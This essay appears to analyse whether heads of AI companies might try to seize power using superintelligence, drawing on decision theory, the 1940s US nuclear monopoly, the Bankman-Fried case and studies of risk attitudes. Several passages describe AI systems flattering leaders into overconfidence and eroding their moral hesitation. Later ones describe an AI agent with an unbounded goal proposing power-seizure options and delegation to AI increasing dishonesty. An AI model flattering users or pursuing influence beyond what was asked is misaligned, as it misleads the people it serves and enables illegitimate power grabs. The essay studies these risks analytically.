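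Founders can become overconfident by treating selected evidence as a fair sample. Suppose a founder thinks a plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and asks an AI for relevant considerations. The AI offers five encouraging ones, and the founder takes each to be twice as likely if the plan is sound than if it is unsound. The founder's confidence should then rise from 50% to 97%. But if the AI would have found five encouraging points for any plan, they are not evidence that this one is sound, and the founder's confidence should stay at 50%.

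Flattery also affects judgements about conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Affirmation from the AI made them less inclined to repair the relationship. A leader who felt some guilt about seizing power might lose it in the same way. Flattery would then weaken an inhibition as well as inflate the leader's estimate of the odds.

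None of these experiments involved executives or decisions on which someone's freedom depended. Developers may also make later systems more candid, but people would still have to choose them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who could choose picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They found it easier to talk to and felt that it understood them, though they did not think its advice was better. The head of an AI company has more choice than any ordinary user, because they can have the company's model trained to be as blunt or as agreeable as they like.

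An honest estimate would stop a leader who thought a coup had a 20% chance of success when the true chance was 5%, but it would encourage one who thought the chance was 5% when it was really 15%. An AI that refused to estimate the odds would not encourage the second leader, but it would also leave the first leader's mistake uncorrected.

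## Do real leaders decide by expected value?

Some leaders may ignore the odds rather than misjudge them, as Bostrom suggested in 2014. We can't use a break-even probability to predict what those leaders will do.

### Three other ways to decide

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people seldom have the time or knowledge to find the best option. Instead they set a target and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house this way might accept the first offer above $400,000 without waiting for a better one.

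Suppose a company head's present life is worth 1, ruling is worth 10 and failure is worth 0. A maximiser would take a chance to seize power with a 90% probability of success, because its expected value is 9. A satisficer with a target of 1 already has enough to stop looking, so may never notice the chance. If a setback cut the value of staying put to 0.9, the satisficer would start looking, but would probably find a merger or a new product long before a coup. Simon expected people to lower their targets when nothing met them, and to raise them when good options were easy to find. A long run of success could therefore leave a company head dissatisfied with a position that once seemed beyond reach.

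The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraint" for a moral limit on what one may do to other people, however much good would come of it. Someone with a constraint against taking power by force would refuse to do so even if success were certain. Someone who strongly disliked coups and wanted as few as possible might stage one to prevent rivals from staging two, but someone with the constraint would not. Still, a constraint against killing doesn't rule out a bloodless takeover, and many people who accept such constraints think they may be broken to prevent a large enough disaster.

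People may also decide by asking what someone like them does in their situation, which the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen called the "logic of appropriateness." Chief executives have established ways to respond to a competitor's new product, but not to a chance to overthrow the government. Military officers in countries with frequent coups do have an established way to respond to such a chance. A founder who sees the job as running a business might therefore ignore an excellent chance to seize power, while one who expects to save humanity might make an attempt even if it would probably fail.

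| Way of deciding | A good opening appears | The leader falls behind | A rival is about to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Acts if the odds beat break-even | Accepts worse odds | Accepts worse odds if the rival's rule would be bad |
| Satisficing | Probably isn't looking | Looks for a remedy | Looks for a remedy |
| Side constraint | Refuses | Refuses | Still refuses |
| Role | Depends on the leader's self-image | Does what the role suggests | May feel a duty to step in |

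It is hard to tell which description fits real leaders, because hardly any get a chance to dominate the world. The United States may have had one in the 1940s.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence. The comparison seems encouraging at first, because the United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world.

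Several people wanted the United States to do more with its nuclear advantage. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In 1947, a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll advised that the country be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this change of policy and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

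The best-known public calls for war came after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Time's *Background For War* quotes Major General Orvil Anderson's offer to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if someone gave him the order. The Air Force removed him as head of its war college.

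The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly said that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces the remark to a 1957 article in *Life* magazine, published just after von Neumann's death. Writers who date the remark itself usually put it in 1950. If they are right, he too was speaking after the first Soviet test, and the quotation is poor evidence of what anyone urged during the American nuclear monopoly.

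The philosopher Bertrand Russell did propose at the time that Western countries threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Earlier, in a letter of September 1945 listed in a chronology from the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he had called preventive war the only way to save the world but said he would never advocate it. Nigel Lawson, who heard him speak at Westminster School in 1948, remembered him calling for a nuclear attack. In the printed version of the talk, however, Russell discusses what would follow if Soviet aggression continued, and Blitz argues that he hoped the threat would prevent a war.

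In private, Russell was less hopeful that a threat would work. He wrote in a letter of 5 May 1948 that he did not think the Soviet Union would yield without war (Russell 1948), so backing a threat came close to choosing war. He expected such a war to ruin Western Europe for centuries, but thought it would be "worth while" because it would lead to a world government.

Russell's letter also reads more like an expected-value calculation than anything Truman is known to have said. Russell weighed a terrible loss against a lasting gain, then considered whether to wait. Military strategists had told him that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bombs, but the first Soviet test came less than sixteen months after he wrote the letter.

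### Why the United States held back

Doubt about winning explains a great deal. The United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). The strategists Russell consulted thought atomic bombs could not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the English Channel.

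A military committee studied the question in more detail in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), which examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about a month. Under the generous assumption that every bomb would reach its target, the committee estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee concluded that this would not make the Soviet Union surrender. For most Soviet people, the attack would confirm official propaganda and strengthen their will to fight. It would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe. Holloway notes that American planners then assumed in their next emergency war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

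That committee reported only three and a half months before the monopoly ended, so its findings can't explain the earlier years. Gentile also shows that since 1946 planners had been relying on a quick atomic offensive to help win a war. But they were planning for a war that the Soviet Union would start, and being willing to use the bombs in that war doesn't mean they thought the bombs were strong enough to justify starting one.

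President Harry Truman also had moral objections. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* recounts Wellerstein's argument that Truman did not fully understand what he had authorised until after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The day after the second bombing, Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his approval. According to Wellerstein (2025), the defence secretary asked Truman in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later, he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

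Much of this account comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, who ran the civilian agency that held the bombs and was arguing against the transfer. He had a reason to notice whatever Truman said that supported his side. But Truman had said similar things to him on other occasions, and Truman's decisions were consistent with them.

Truman's objection to using the bomb was not absolute. In September 1948, he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order its use, but would do so if necessary. A draft of the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* from the same year argued that renouncing the bomb on moral grounds would endanger Western Europe. Truman's refusal to start a war seems to have been much firmer. He wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", though Gentile warns that Truman was describing the 1940s in terms of a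 later policy of deterrence.

Supporters of preventive war could not start one on their own because authority over the bombs was divided. A civilian agency kept them, and by September 1948 official policy left the decision to use them to the president alone. General Anderson argued for preventive war in speeches and lost his job. Divided authority doesn't explain why the president held back, and it was partly a result of his restraint, since he had chosen to keep the bombs out of military hands.

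Doubt about winning therefore seems enough to explain American restraint until at least 1948. Moral restraint probably mattered most in keeping preventive war from becoming a serious proposal that had to be rejected on its merits. The policy paper NSC-68 gave both kinds of reason in April 1950. In the passage Blitz quotes, it called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans and expressed doubt that winning a war would settle the ideological conflict.

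### Was it a fair test?

The main objection to taking comfort from this episode is that the American advantage was too weak. In the online discussion that KatjaGrace led, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it had the only atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe if attacked. The committee's findings support the second reader.

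The case proves little, because an expected-value maximiser could have made the same choice as Truman. Suppose American leaders valued the existing world at 1, lasting dominance at 1.5, and a war that lost Western Europe at 0.5. War would then have had the higher expected value only if the chance of gaining dominance was above 50%, and nobody with thirteen bombs could have been that confident.

The episode does count against the idea that American leaders valued dominance enormously. By expected value, a leader who saw even a 5% chance of achieving it, and valued it at more than 10.5 times the existing world, should have attacked. But Truman would have left office within a few years and handed world dominance to whoever won the next election. A founder who seized power would expect to keep it, so the prize would be far larger for them.

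Moral restraint and military weakness are also hard to separate. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that whether someone has a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on their values. Thirteen bombs that would kill hundreds of thousands of people give less of an advantage to a leader who can't bear to use them.

### Bankman-Fried's coin

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the best-known founder to have endorsed gambling on expected value. On 6 January 2022, he recorded *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* for the podcast Conversations with Tyler. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would really double the value, then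 accepted the hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. *Fermi Paradox and the St Petersburg Paradox* reprints Bankman-Fried's reply that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

Each round of this game raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds, the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that any Earth is left is only about 0.12%. After a hundred rounds, the expected number is about 7.2 and the chance that any Earth is left is less than one in 10²⁹. Someone who maximises expected value and counts every Earth as worth the same would still keep playing.

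FTX collapsed within days in November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy, as Pushkin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Revisited* (2022) recounts. 80,000 Hours, which had presented Bankman-Fried as a model of an ambitious career, withdrew its endorsement the following week. At his trial in October 2023, Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he had talked of being happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made it more than twice as good. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to help them, but her account matches what he had told Cowen in public before anyone accused him of a crime.

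The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan referred to the coin flip and said that Bankman-Fried regretted making a bad bet on the likelihood of getting caught. That month, Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reprinted his exchange with Bankman-Fried in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

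The case shows that someone who professes this attitude to risk can gain control of billions of dollars, and that few people object to the attitude while the bets are paying off. It doesn't show how common such people are, because Bankman-Fried became the standard example only after he failed. It also doesn't establish that expected-value reasoning caused the fraud. He was gambling largely with customers' money, so a much more cautious person might have found some of the same bets attractive. And once the losses were large, any executive facing ruin might have hidden them and hoped for a recovery.

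On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried was asked whether the richest people would eventually all be risk-neutral philanthropists. He doubted that all of them would be, but he expected people trying to help the world to be over-represented among the most successful, and perhaps also among the least successful.

The arithmetic supports this for anyone who is risk neutral, whatever their motives. If 1,000 founders each take ten double-or-nothing bets at 51%, about one ends up 1,024 times richer and the rest are ruined. If cautious founders rarely grow their fortunes more than a hundredfold, the survivor will be richer than nearly all of them, even if there are a hundred cautious founders for every reckless one. Real founders don't usually stake everything ten times, but a weaker version of the same process would still make the very richest founders unrepresentative.

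### What a leader's past predicts

In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam tested whether leaders' personal histories affect how they use force. They compared the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who served between 1875 and 2004 with the military disputes and wars their countries started. The leaders most likely to start a dispute or war had served in the armed forces without seeing combat, or had once been rebels. Horowitz, Stam and Cali Ellis developed the argument in their book *Why Leaders Fight* (2015).

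A plausible explanation of the first result is that military service makes force seem like a normal tool, while combat teaches people its consequences. Former rebels have already risked their lives for power and won, which may reflect both their tolerance for risk and their confidence. Founders of very successful companies have also succeeded against long odds, though usually at far less personal risk.

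These are correlations, and countries that expect a war may choose a different kind of leader. The findings still make it unlikely that all leaders would do the same thing in the same position. They don't show that leaders fail to maximise expected utility, because two people with different values or beliefs can both maximise it and choose differently. The findings also may not apply to overthrowing one's own government, which, unlike starting a dispute with another country, is not a normal power of office.

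Founders look less extreme than Bankman-Fried when their attitudes to risk are measured directly. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees in an experiment with 2,288 people. The entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks, but when they made choices for real money, they were about as risk-averse as the others. They differed only in being less averse to losses.

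Lower loss aversion could make a leader more willing to try to seize power. For the company head in the earlier example who had accepted second place, removing loss aversion would lower the required chance of success from 86% to about 66%.

Holm, Opper and Nee (2013), in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, compared 700 chief executives from China's Yangzi delta with 200 other people. The executives were no more willing to bet on chance, but they were more willing to take risks that depended on other people, by competing against them or trusting them. The risk in trying to seize power also depends mostly on other people, so an executive who would refuse a coin toss might accept similar odds against a rival.

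Neither experiment involved stakes close to prison or control of a country, and both studied fairly ordinary firms. They suggest that founders in general are not reckless, but they are weaker evidence about the few people running the leading AI companies.

### Are powerful people worse than average?

How a leader would use power depends on temperament as well as attitude to risk. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) argues that powerful people are only modestly worse than average. Most of them care about their children and pets, give something to charity, and rarely hurt people for pleasure. The paper attributes the terrible things past rulers did mainly to greed, bad information and fear of losing power. A ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have little reason for greed or fear and could always ask it for the truth, so secure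 power might make a fairly decent person better over time.

On this basis, the essay puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome under a single ruler at 90% to 99%. It acknowledges that these figures are guesses and that no ruler has ever held power of this kind. The starting point has some support, since a meta-analysis by Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) found only a weak positive link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader.

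But a modest difference in the average can produce a large difference at the extreme. Suppose cruelty follows a bell curve, and the average for powerful people is half a standard deviation higher than for everyone else. People more than three standard deviations above everyone else's average would then be about 4.6 times as common among the powerful.

The people who seize power also tend to be more ruthless than other powerful people. Suppose 10 out of 100 company heads are ruthless, and that when an opening appears, each ruthless head has a 20% chance of trying to seize power and each of the others has a 1% chance. On average, the ruthless ten would make two attempts and the other ninety would make 0.9, so the ruthless ten would account for about 69% of attempts. The essay concedes that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. Its reassurance therefore applies better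 to someone who gains control of superintelligence without seeking it than to someone who breaks the law to get it.

Believing that power improves people could even encourage someone to seize it. An altruistic founder who believed this would raise their estimate of how well they would rule, and could dismiss doubts about their present character because they expected power to improve it.

### Leaving the plan to an AI

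People who satisfice or follow a role are safer than maximisers partly because they never look for a chance to seize power. An AI agent could search on their behalf. If a leader told it to keep finding ways to increase the company's influence, its goal would have no stopping point, even if the leader would have been content with much less. The agent might then present an option the leader would never have thought of, with an estimate of the odds of success.

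Delegation can also weaken moral restraint. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine a general goal, ranging from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. They could profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie. A leader might likewise approve a goal whose pursuit involved acts the leader would have refused to order.

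Cheating on a die roll is far less serious than a coup, and it would be hard for a leader to approve a plan to seize power without understanding its purpose. Developers could also train AI systems to point out what a plan would do to other people.

Acting more like a maximiser would make a leader more dangerous if their preferences were linear and only habit or a lack of imagination had been holding them back. A leader with logarithmic preferences and an equal share of the future to lose would still have good reason not to try to seize power unless success was likely.
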